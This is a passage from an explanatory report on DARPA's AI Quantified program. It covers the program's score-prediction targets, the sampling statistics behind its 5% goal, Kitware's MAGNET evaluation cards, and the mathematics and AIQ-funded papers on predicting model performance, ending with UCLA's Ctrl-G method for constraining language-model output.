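In an amendment to the solicitation, DARPA set 16 June 2026 as the target date for awards and 22 June as the expected start. No list of the selected teams seems to be public, though DARPA may have announced awards without much coverage. No results are known. If work began on time, the teams are less than four months into Phase 1, which starts with theory and early software; most of the experiments come later.

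## What does AI Quantified try to predict, and how is it scored?

Teams in AI Quantified (AIQ) take a generative model as it is and predict how well it will do on tasks nobody has given it yet, whereas teams in ANSR and CLARA decide what goes into their systems. In the program's 2024 solicitation, DARPA hypothesized that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can make such predictions reliable enough to count as guarantees.

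### The complaint about quizzes

AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, compares current AI tests to the quizzes people take. Someone who can work out 17 × 24 can usually do it when a teacher rewords the question, so a quiz gives some evidence of ability. In DARPA's announcement of the program, Shafto sees no reason to assume the same is true of a model.

DARPA also objects to how researchers score these quizzes. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but in the solicitation DARPA attributes this to poor scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right, and the model gets each digit right independently. When its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its test score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap.

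In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used AIQ funding to test how rewording a question affects language models' answers. They had a language model reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded any version that failed automatic checks for identical meaning. On a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with these checks 92–98% of the time. Thirteen models then answered every version, with random sampling switched off so that differences would come from the wording.

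Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. On one benchmark of school mathematics, GPT-3.5's most common answer across the different wordings differed from its original answer on 12.7% of questions. Its accuracy rose by only 1.5 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Across all the models and benchmarks, up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong in this way. The complaint therefore applies much more to individual answers than to average scores, and AIQ's main numerical target concerns scores.

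### Three levels of prediction

DARPA divides the problem into three capability levels. The first two questions in this table are invented, and the third is DARPA's own:

| Level | Example question | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model solves 240 of 300 arithmetic problems. What will it score on 100 more? | Predicted score within 5% of the measured score |
| Classes of problems | A model can convert units and read a fuel table. Can it answer questions that need both skills? | Correct prediction of its responses, and brevity |
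| Natural classes | Would Llama or Phi-2 do better at logical reasoning? | Choosing the model that performs best |

At the first level, DARPA suggests leave-k-out cross-validation. A team sets aside k problems, predicts the model's score on them from its results on the rest, and repeats this with other sets of k. This is the easiest kind of generalization because the problems set aside closely resemble the rest.

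The second level covers broader regions, which DARPA describes by language ability, type of problem and subject. It also covers combinations of skills. Suppose a model converts units correctly 90% of the time and reads tables correctly 90% of the time. If combining the tasks creates no new difficulty, it will answer a question that requires both correctly between 80% and 90% of the time. The exact rate depends on how often the two errors occur together. But a longer question may confuse the model, and then its success rate could be much lower. A useful theory has to predict when this will happen.

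At the third level, teams start with a class of problems and work out what kind of model suits it. DARPA hopes that some of this mathematics will apply before training, when a developer can still change the design easily. If there are only two candidate models, a random guess picks the better one half the time, so teams would have to use a theory to choose correctly many times before the results were good evidence that it works.

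### Theorists, testers and "closed" models

Teams in the first technical area (TA1) derive mathematical results about generalization and write software that turns them into predictions. They test the software on their own data and must state the main assumptions behind its accuracy at scale. Teams in the second area (TA2) check these predictions on larger collections of models and data, and a government team helps them develop the tests. No organisation can work in both areas, even as a subcontractor, so a different organisation always checks a TA1 team's predictions.

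The program has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. Phase 1 covers specific problems and classes of problems, and Phase 2 covers combinations of classes and the choice of model architecture.

DARPA told applicants in 2024 that the tests would use open models "such as Llama", plus at least one of five others:

- phi-2, a language model from Microsoft
- ViT, which classifies images
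- Llava and Kosmos-2, which handle both images and text
- Stable Diffusion, which generates images

The mixture was meant to show that a theory applies to more than one kind of model. Anyone can download these models and inspect their weights, but companies usually keep the weights of their most capable models secret. DARPA therefore planned to "close" the open models by fine-tuning them (training them further on additional data).

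The solicitation doesn't explain this step, but HigherGov's contract listing, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, gives the program's goal as assessing models without access to their internals. The evaluators would presumably withhold the new weights so that a team couldn't base its predictions on the exact model it had downloaded. They could still inspect the model afterwards to find out why a prediction failed.

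A fine-tuned Llama is an imperfect imitation of a secret model. It keeps its published architecture and usually much of its earlier behaviour, so a team would know far more about it than about a commercial system whose design is unknown. The listing justifies the approach on the grounds that open and proprietary architectures are similar, an assumption the tests would need to check.

DARPA amended the solicitation several times. The original version and Amendment 01, both dated 4 June 2024, list the same models and 5% target. The amendment added criteria for judging applicants' abstracts. According to Grantexec's page on the program, Amendment 04 kept the three capability levels. It is unclear whether any later amendment changed the models or the target.

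### What "within 5%" could mean

DARPA requires first-level predictions to be "within 5% of the test value", which could mean within 5% of the score or within 5 percentage points. If a model scores 40% on the held-out problems, a prediction between 38% and 42% would pass under the first reading, and one between 35% and 45% would pass under the second.

The two rules differ most for low scores. For a model that scores 4%, the relative rule accepts predictions from 3.8% to 4.2%, while the absolute rule accepts anything from 0% to 9%. A theory could therefore pass under the absolute rule without distinguishing a model that can do a task occasionally from one that can't do it at all.

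Faghih and colleagues' results on school mathematics show how much the choice matters. If someone had predicted that each model's average accuracy across the different wordings would equal its accuracy on the original questions, the prediction would have been wrong by more than 5 percentage points for eight of the thirteen models, and by more than 5% of the measured value for eleven.

The solicitation's text also doesn't specify what share of predictions must meet the target. A method that is within 5% on nine out of ten predictions is much less useful for a guarantee than one that almost never misses, unless the less reliable method can identify its unreliable predictions in advance.

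### How much of an error is chance?

Even a perfect theory can miss the target because the test score is only an estimate. Suppose a model answers 80% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and evaluators choose 400 of them at random. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a score between 76% and 84%, which is within roughly two standard errors of the true value.

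With 100 questions, the range widens to about 8 points either way. A theory that correctly predicted 80% accuracy would then miss the measured score by more than the 5-point limit about one time in five. If a team uses the model's score on one random set of 400 questions to predict its score on another, both scores contain sampling error. They will differ by more than 5 points about 7% of the time, even though the model and the type of question are the same.

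Chance can also obscure the third-level choices. If one model's true score is 80% and another's is 82%, a 400-question test will often rank them in the wrong order. Evaluators need either more questions or models whose true scores differ more.

The calculation of standard error uses an approximation that works well for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict guarantee instead. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, it states that

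P(|measured average − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

It is "distribution-free", meaning it holds however the scores are distributed. For an estimate within 5 points with 95% confidence, ε is 0.05 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 737.8, so the evaluators need 738 questions. The approximation needs only about 246 for a model that scores 80%, because it accounts for how much such scores vary.

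Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. Under the relative version of DARPA's rule, the margin is only 2 points at a score of 40%, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require 4,612 questions.

The strict margin of 5 points requires 740 independent questions. If evaluators instead write 74 problems in ten wordings each, and the model responds to all ten versions of a problem in the same way, the test contains only 74 independent results and the margin grows to about 16 points. Rewordings can measure consistency, but evaluators can't count each one as a new problem.

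A further problem, described in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Moran and Saho, 2026), is that generative models produce open-ended output, so it is often unclear what to measure and whether a finite sample can measure it reliably. A program can easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but two careful people may disagree about whether an intelligence summary is misleading.

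### Predicting scores from a few questions

Evaluators can't ask hundreds of questions for every combination of model and task. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), written with AIQ funding, presents a method for predicting scores from much less data. The method compares a model's answers with other models' answers to similar questions, and estimates the model's score from the five models that behave most like it.

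They tested the method on one collection of 18 tasks and 93 models, and another of 16 tasks and 45 models. A model's score on eight questions from each task it had been tested on differed from its full score by an average of 9.2 points in the first collection and 8.1 in the second. Combining that score with the method reduced the average difference to 7.3 and 5.0 points.

On tasks where a model had answered no questions, the best methods were off by an average of about 7 to 17 points, depending on the collection and how much other data was available. Only the 5.0-point result meets DARPA's target, and only if the target is read in absolute terms. Because that result is an average, some individual predictions are further off.

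These results make the method look useful for saving money, but they don't show how AIQ's theories will do in the program's own evaluation. Eight questions is a very small sample, though Helm and colleagues did make the test harder by excluding other models from the same developer. But the method estimates performance statistically from past results. Their proof shows that, under stated assumptions and with enough reference models, it does at least as well as an earlier method. The proof doesn't guarantee that its predictions will be within 5%.

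### Why a correct average can hide rare failures

Suppose a theory predicts that a model will answer every question correctly, and the model scores 96%. The error is 4 points, so the prediction passes whether the 5% rule means 5 percentage points or 5% of the actual score, which is 4.8 points. But the theory predicted no failures, and the model fails four times in every hundred. That failure rate might be acceptable in a system that summarises reports, but probably not in one that decides whether a vehicle carries civilians.

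A larger average error can matter less than a smaller one. A prediction of 70% for a model that scores 78% misses the target, but the model does better than a commander relying on the prediction would expect. A prediction of 99.99% for a model that scores 99% meets the target, even though the model fails a hundred times as often as predicted.

Very rare failures may not appear in the test. A model that fails on one question in a thousand has a 67% chance of finishing a 400-question test without a mistake. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 trials without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million would take about three million such trials.

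Hoeffding's inequality gives a particularly loose margin for those 3,000 clean trials, about 2.5 percentage points, because it allows for much more variable results than the evaluators saw. Both limits also apply to averages, so a model that meets them might still fail every time an order contains a double negative.

A theory could in principle do better than testing by proving that a whole class of failures is impossible. DARPA's 5% target doesn't reward this directly, although the solicitation allows results about models' limits as well as their abilities.

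### MAGNET and its evaluation cards

The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to lead AIQ's testing as a TA2 performer, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit (MAGNET) to do this.

The MAGNET toolkit checks whether a theory's claims about a model are true, whereas an ordinary benchmark ranks models by their scores. *MAGNET*, the toolkit's 2025 workshop paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gives the central question as whether a theoretical guarantee holds in experiments, given its assumptions. The researchers record each claim on a structured "evaluation card", and the software runs a repeatable experiment to verify or falsify it.

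Kitware describes the cards as a "contract" between developers and evaluators that documents important data about the system, the limits within which the claim applies, and the claim itself. A card for a first-level prediction might contain the following, with invented details:

- **Claim.** In at least 95% of tests, the predicted score is within 5 percentage points of the measured score.
- **Limits.** The claim applies to fine-tuned Llama models and arithmetic problems in English, and evaluators draw the problems at random from a named collection.
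- **Experiment.** Evaluators run 100 independent tests of 738 problems each, with a fixed version of the software and a fixed method of marking.
- **Grounds for rejection.** The claim fails if 12 or more predictions miss.

The last line allows for chance. If the claim is true, at most five predictions in 100 should miss on average, and the chance of 12 or more misses is below 1%. A claim that every prediction will be within 5 points would be easier to falsify, since a single miss would disprove it.

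The card can work as a contract only if the theorists commit to it before they see the results. Otherwise they could narrow the limits after each failure until only the successes remained. The claim also has to be precise enough that results could prove it wrong. A prediction that a score will fall between 10% and 90% will nearly always be right, but it won't help anyone decide whether to use a model.

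A test can fail even when the mathematics is correct, because the model may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For example, a theorem might assume that errors on different questions are independent, while the model makes the same mistake on every question about fractions. Evaluators also have to rule out faulty software and incorrect marking.

If the claim passes 100 tests on arithmetic, it likewise has support only for that collection and those models, not for medical advice. Kitware plans to use generative and adversarial methods to create difficult problems from outside the original subject area. These can help find where a claim stops being true, but a failure on them counts against the claim only if the card's limits include such problems.

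MAGNET was still a prototype when the workshop paper appeared. DepScope's package index entry, *aiq-magnet*, lists a public version 0.0.1 in October 2025. The toolkit depends on the software for HELM, a collection of language model benchmarks, so it can build on tests that other researchers already use.

By August 2026, Kitware was describing MAGNET as an open-source system for evaluating guarantees. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) also reports that Shafto presented recent work on using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such checks would catch errors in the mathematics, and MAGNET would test whether the assumptions fit real models.

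No scores for individual AIQ theories seem to be public. DARPA's schedule for applicants had the 18-month Phase 1 ending in July 2026, but SRI did not receive its contract until May 2025, four months after the planned start. Eighteen months from then would be November 2026, so the first full evaluation may not have finished.

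## What mathematics does AI Quantified rest on, and what has it shown?

AIQ does not rest on a single theory. In the solicitation, DARPA listed promising mathematics for each capability level and let applicants propose anything else they could defend. The examples include limits on how fast a function can change, a theory of how models combine skills, and equations for how information moves through a transformer, the network design used in most language models. The solicitation also cites a personal communication from Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University who later co-wrote AIQ-funded work.

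This mathematics would be of little use if models gained abilities without warning as they grew, so DARPA also took a side in a dispute about whether they do.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, including certain kinds of arithmetic, that were absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which DARPA cited, argues that the jump often comes from the scoring rule.

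A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training lowers its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. If the loss per token is ℓ, that probability is about e^(−ℓ). Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is correct, as with the digits of the earlier five-digit answer. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a ten-token answer is correct with probability p¹⁰, which is 35% when p is 0.90 and 60% when p is 0.95.

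Suppose that each tenfold increase in a model's size halves its loss:

| Relative size | Loss per token | Tokens correct | Ten-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 61% |

The loss falls at a steady rate, but a 100-question test would almost certainly give the smallest model a score of zero.

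Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they rescored GPT-3 models' multiplication and addition by counting how many tokens had to change to correct an answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. On larger sets of questions, even the weaker models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

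DARPA treated the matter as proven, which goes too far. The formula p¹⁰ assumes independent errors, and real errors may cluster. At 90% accuracy per token, a model that gets each ten-token answer either entirely right or entirely wrong produces 90% exact matches, while a model that makes exactly one mistake in every answer produces none. A smooth curve for per-token accuracy therefore doesn't determine the curve for exact matches.

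In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous scores.

Jason Wei, who had co-written an influential 2022 paper on emergence, made the more practical objection that people often care about the exact answer. A fuel calculation with one wrong digit may be useless even if that digit is close to the right one. A smooth score helps a commander only if someone can convert it into the chance of a correct answer.

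Schaeffer and another group of colleagues showed in 2024 why this conversion is difficult for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It will choose that option if the three wrong ones have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. To predict the score, a theory must also predict how the model distributes probability among the wrong answers. Better scoring can make some apparent jumps disappear, but AIQ's teams still have to predict the scores that matter to users.

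### Lipschitz continuity and nearby problems

For specific problems, DARPA's first example was Lipschitz continuity. A function f has this property if there is a constant K such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The constant limits how steep the function can be. If K is 2, inputs that are 0.01 apart can't give outputs more than 0.02 apart. A measurement at one point then provides a guarantee about all its neighbours, including ones nobody has tested.

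For a simple network, engineers can calculate an upper limit on K from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in that input. Units that are only on or off, like those in the earlier verification example, add no stretching, so multiplying the norms gives a valid limit for the whole network. But ten layers with a norm of 3 give a limit of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That guarantees only that a change of 0.001 in the input will change the output by no more than about 59, which doesn't help in predicting a score between 0 and 1.

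The product can also be much larger than the true constant. Suppose the first layer turns x into two copies of x, and the second subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always zero, so the true constant is zero, but each layer has a norm of √2 and their product is 2. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast in every case.

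The multiplications that make transformers hard to verify also make their Lipschitz constants hard to bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite, but it may still be too large to be useful.

For language, it is also unclear what "nearby" should mean. Adding "not" to an order changes one word but should reverse the response, so a good model's output has to change sharply there. Two wordings with the same meaning should get the same answer, but in the tests by Faghih and colleagues they sometimes didn't. A useful guarantee needs a measure of distance that reflects what makes a problem hard for the model.

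### Measuring the distance between models

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, avoid part of this problem by measuring the distance between models instead of questions. They assume that models which give similar answers will have similar scores. AIQ funded the work under award HR00112520026. The method has four steps:

1. The new model and a group of reference models, whose full scores are already known, answer the same m questions.
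2. An embedding program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. The distance between two models is the overall difference between their lists.
3. A technique called multidimensional scaling represents each model as a point in a space with few dimensions, keeping the distances as accurate as possible. The team used eight dimensions.
4. A regression estimates how scores vary across this space and uses the new model's position to predict its score.

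The supporting theorem uses a simpler version of step 4, in which the new model receives the score of its nearest neighbour. Its main assumption is that the score is Lipschitz continuous in the space of models, with a constant γ. If the nearest neighbour appears to be a distance δ away, and each model's estimated position is within c of its true one, the prediction error is at most

γ(2c + δ).

For example, with γ = 0.5, c = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the prediction would be within 4.5 percentage points. Adding reference models reduces δ if they are varied enough to include close matches for any new model.

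Limiting c is harder if models' answers vary randomly. The theorem takes its limit from *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025), which requires the number of repeated answers per question to grow faster than the cube of the number of models. For 93 models, the cube is about 804,000. The problem disappears if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, and Helm and colleagues point out that many evaluations use settings that make answers repeatable.

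The theorem proves that enough reference models and answers can make the error as small as desired, but it doesn't give a value for γ or the number of models needed for a 5% error. In the worst case, if γ is 2 and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% requires a reference model within 0.025 of every possible position. Covering a line of length 1 this way takes 20 models, and an eight-dimensional cube with sides of that length takes 20⁸, or 25.6 billion. Real models probably occupy only a small part of the space, so the method can do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

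The team tested the method with up to 95 models on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public collection of language model tests. For each prediction, they left out every reference model from the same family as the new one, such as other versions of Llama. They averaged the results over 1,024 random selections of questions. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Task | Mean score of reference models | Own score on 16 questions | DKPS with 16 questions | Own score on 64 questions | DKPS with 64 questions |
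|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical exam | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The team calls the method Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS). With 16 questions, it nearly halved the error on legal reasoning and translation. On mathematics, simply marking the model's answers worked slightly better than DKPS with 16 questions and much better with 64. With 64 questions, combining DKPS with a standard method for handling differences in question difficulty brought the average error on all four tasks below 5 points, as did simply marking the answers.

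Helm and colleagues say the method can reach the same accuracy with less than a tenth as many questions. On legal reasoning, DKPS with one question had an error of 9.0 points, slightly lower than the error from marking 16 answers. But guessing the reference models' mean score, without asking the new model anything, gave an error of only 9.3 points, so most of that reduction in questions comes from knowing how other models did. On mathematics, the single question helped more, reducing the error from 23.4 to 14.7 points.

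In the translation results, the models' scores are so similar that the same uninformed guess is within 5 points on average. Meeting the 5% target can therefore mean little on an easy task, so any test of an AIQ theory needs this baseline for comparison.

The experiments benchmark a related method and don't test the theorem directly, since the team used linear regression, which was more accurate than copying the nearest neighbour. A nearest-neighbour prediction also can't exceed the best reference model's score, so it would underestimate a model that is better than all its predecessors.

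Another limitation is that every model has to answer the same questions. In one public collection of evaluations, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. The later method by Helm and colleagues, which predicts scores from incomplete test records, therefore compares answers to similar questions too. It calculates the similarity between models i and i′ as

A(i, i′) = Σ k_Q(q, q′) k_R(x, x′) / Σ k_Q(q, q′).

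Here k_Q measures how similar two questions are, and k_R measures how similar the models' answers are. A pair of answers to two algebra problems counts heavily, while an algebra answer paired with a legal one counts for little. The team proved that the estimated positions become more accurate as models answer more questions, even if no two models answer the same question. The limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If the questions' average similarity halves, the limit quadruples.

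Priebe and another group tested a related assumption about individual sentences in *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026). They examined whether machine translation from English to Zulu keeps similar sentences close together. They drew 500 random sets of four English sentences and found the ten new sentences nearest the centre of each set. If translation preserved the arrangement, the ten machine translations should have fallen within the region enclosed by human translations of the original four. On average, 5.5 of the ten did. The test reduced 1,024 dimensions to two, which may have distorted some distances, but translation clearly preserved the arrangement only in part. Whether AIQ funded this work is unconfirmed.

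### A theory of combined skills

For classes of problems, DARPA cited *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023). The theory starts with a graph that links each piece of text to the k skills a reader needs to understand it, and assumes that these skills are selected at random. It also assumes that a model's error rate on comprehension questions closely follows its excess loss, the part of its loss above the unavoidable minimum.

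The random connections between skills and texts prevent a model with few errors from lacking many skills. Suppose there are 100 skills and 10,000 texts, and each text uses three random skills. Each skill then appears in about 300 texts. A model that fails on 500 texts could fail on every text that uses one particular skill, but not on every text that uses either of two skills, because there are about 594 of those. If the skills instead came in fixed groups of three, 300 failures would be enough to cover every text that uses any of the three skills in a group.

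The theory's main prediction is that if a model's excess loss falls by a factor of k′, the guarantee for combinations of k′ skills will match the previous guarantee for single skills. For example, suppose a model fails on 4% of texts. On a task made up of two randomly chosen texts, it will fail on at least one no more than 8% of the time. If a larger model halves the failure rate to 2%, the limit for pairs falls to 4%, the smaller model's failure rate on single texts.

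A thousand skills form about 8 trillion groups of five, far too many for a model to have been trained on each one. A model that handles most of them must therefore be generalizing to combinations it hasn't seen.

Arora, Goyal and others tested this idea in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). They gave models a topic and k randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of logical argument, and asked for a few sentences that used all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with k = 5, and the team calculated that it was unlikely to have seen many of those combinations in training. Language models did most of the marking and people checked samples, so the scores also depend on how well the markers recognised each skill.

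This supports the broad claim that models can combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't give AIQ the predictions it needs. Nobody has a complete list of skills or of the texts that require them, and real skills often occur together, as algebra and arithmetic do. The calculation for pairs also assumes that a combined task is no harder than its separate parts, so it can't predict when a model that converts units and reads fuel tables correctly will fail at a task that requires both.

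### Transformers as interacting particles

For natural classes, one of DARPA's references was *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), which treats each token as a particle on the surface of a sphere and each layer of the network as a short step in time. Attention makes each token move towards the others, especially those it already resembles. In the simplest version, token x_i moves according to

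dx_i/dt = P[Σ_j e^(β x_i·x_j) x_j / Σ_j e^(β x_i·x_j)].

The product x_i·x_j measures how closely two tokens point in the same direction, β controls how much more weight attention gives to similar tokens, and P keeps the tokens on the sphere as they move.

With only two tokens at an angle θ, the equation reduces to

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ/(1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ))).

The right-hand side is negative for any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the tokens move closer together. If they start at right angles and β is 1, the angle initially shrinks by 0.54 radians per unit of time. If β is 9, it initially shrinks by only 0.00025 radians per unit of time, and the tokens stay well apart for hundreds of units of time.

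Geshkovski and colleagues proved that larger groups of tokens also merge. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, tokens that start in random positions will almost surely converge on a single point. A network that reached this state would have lost the differences between words. Before then, the tokens can spend a long time in several separate clusters. This stage may be more relevant to real networks, which have a limited number of layers.

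These results explain a tendency of attention, but they leave out much of what makes one model better than another. The simplest equations use the same fixed weights in every layer and omit both training data and the other processing that transformers do between attention steps. DARPA gives the example of choosing between Llama and phi-2 for logical reasoning. Both are transformers, so a theory of what all transformers have in common doesn't help with that choice.

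### When does a deeper network help?

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, used AIQ funding to study a narrower design choice, how many layers a transformer should have and how wide they should be. They chose a task for which they could calculate the answer. Each prompt contains P examples, each made up of D numbers and a result, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights change from one prompt to the next. The model has to infer them from the examples and predict the result for a new set of numbers, without changing its own weights. This is a simple form of in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn from examples in a prompt.

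The team simplified attention so that its response to similarity is linear instead of exponential. For the simplest data, they found that a trained network with L layers does the same as L steps of gradient descent, a standard way of reducing error, on the examples in the prompt. The error then depends on L and on α = P/D, the number of examples per unknown weight. If an error of 1 means the model has learned nothing, their loss formula gives 1/(1 + α) for one layer. For infinitely many layers, it gives 1 − α, or zero once α reaches 1. (The paper prints the one-layer error as (1 + α)⁻², which doesn't follow from its own formula and would make one layer better than infinitely many when α = 0.5.)

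| Examples per unknown (α) | Error with one layer | Error with infinitely many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |

Depth therefore helps most when there are about as many examples as unknowns, and makes little difference when examples are plentiful. The team trained small networks with 32 unknowns to check the calculation, and the final errors closely matched the predicted curves.

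They also predicted what happens under distribution shift. If the inputs follow the same statistical pattern in every training prompt, the network builds that pattern into its weights instead of learning a general method. With a single unknown and plentiful examples, their formula reduces to a relative error of (1 − r)^(2L), where L is the number of layers and r is the variance of the new inputs divided by that of the training inputs. A relative error of 1 means the network does no better than if it had learned nothing. When r is 1.5, adding layers reduces the relative error, from 0.25 with one layer to 0.004 with four. When r is 3, adding layers increases it, from 4 with one layer to 256 with four.

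The network learned a more general method when the pattern varied at random between training prompts. Depth then helped even with unlimited examples. For data with certain regular statistical properties, the loss followed a scaling law:

loss = c_t t^(−β_t) + c_N N^(−β_N) + c_L L^(−β_L) + c_P P^(−β_P).

Here t is the number of training steps, N the width, L the depth and P the number of examples in a prompt. The exponents depend on the data. Because width and depth have separate terms, a very wide network can still perform badly if it is too shallow. For a fixed computing budget, the best depth grows in proportion to N^(β_N/β_L). For example, if β_N were 1 and β_L were 2, a network four times as wide should be twice as deep.

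This scaling law is derived, whereas many are curves fitted to past results, so the team can explain why its exponents change with the data. It is also the closest of these results to what DARPA wanted at the third level, because the derivation goes from a class of problems to a suitable network. But the problems are sets of random numbers with linear answers, and nobody has derived the corresponding exponents for legal questions or intelligence summaries.

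Cengiz Pehlevan's group at Harvard has published other work under the same award, AIQ-HR00112520041. Letey and colleagues (2025) studied how performance depends on the match between training tasks and test tasks in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) covers a different type of network, which processes inputs in sequence and carries information forward from each step. These studies may help explain learning in general, but they are even further from predicting a language model's test score.

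### Other funded work and the missing Phase 1 result

Helm and Priebe's award also paid for *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026), a paper on classifying models without access to their internals. *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, from the University of Maryland, describes a project with New York University to develop benchmarks that can help guarantee the accuracy and robustness of language models. The project's aims resemble AIQ's, but its connection to the program is unconfirmed. AIQ funding for Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang, two Maryland researchers who work on the reliability of AI, is also unconfirmed.

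Kitware gave no Phase 1 result against the 5% target in December 2025, and it is unclear whether Kitware, DARPA or the National Institute of Standards and Technology has published one since. The research papers can't substitute for that result because each team chose its own tasks and checked its own predictions. Helm and colleagues report prediction errors in the right units, but these are averages from a benchmark, and their theorem doesn't limit the error to 5% for an individual model. Bordelon and colleagues derived much more exact predictions, but for networks that don't process language.

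## Do these methods work on frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. No team in ANSR, AIQ or CLARA seems to have published a guarantee about such a model's overall behaviour, but some of the methods partly apply. A developer can force a model's text to obey a formal rule, and an evaluator can put a statistical bound on its score for a fixed task. Proofs about the entire network are still far off, and the scores that AIQ is meant to predict can depend heavily on how the testers run and mark the test.

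### How Ctrl-G makes text obey a rule

ANSR's most direct contribution to language models is Ctrl-G, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the program's algorithm teams. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) lists ANSR award FA8750-23-2-0004 among its funding sources.

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A user can ask it to include a certain phrase, but the output may not contain it. Forcing the model to include the phrase is difficult because a token that looks harmless now can make the phrase hard to fit in later. To calculate the exact chance that the phrase will appear, a program would have to add up the probabilities of all the continuations that contain it. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible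 continuations of 20 tokens.

Ctrl-G replaces this calculation with an approximate one, in three steps:

1. **Imitate the language model.** The team collects samples of the model's writing and trains a hidden Markov model (HMM) on them. An HMM is a much simpler model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states. Its current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so it needs no other memory of the text.
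2. **Turn the rule into an automaton.** For the rule "the text must contain the phrase *hold fire*", the automaton has three states: no match yet, "hold" just written, and phrase complete. It accepts a text only if it finishes in the third state. A program can join such automata with "and", "or" and "not", for example to add a limit on length.
3. **Reweight each token.** For every candidate token, the HMM and the automaton together give an estimate of the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule. Ctrl-G multiplies this by the language model's own probability for the token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

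If α is the rule and x_t is the token at position t, then

p(x_t | earlier tokens, α) ∝ p_LM(x_t | earlier tokens) × p_HMM(α | tokens up to x_t).

Suppose the text so far is "The patrol will", and the language model gives "advance" a probability of 70%, "wait" 20% and "hold" 10%. The HMM estimates a 2% chance that the finished text will include "hold fire" if the next word is "advance", 3% if it is "wait" and 40% if it is "hold". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.014, 0.006 and 0.040, which rescale to 23% for "advance", 10% for "wait" and 67% for "hold". The model will probably write "hold", but it can still write "advance" and include the phrase later.

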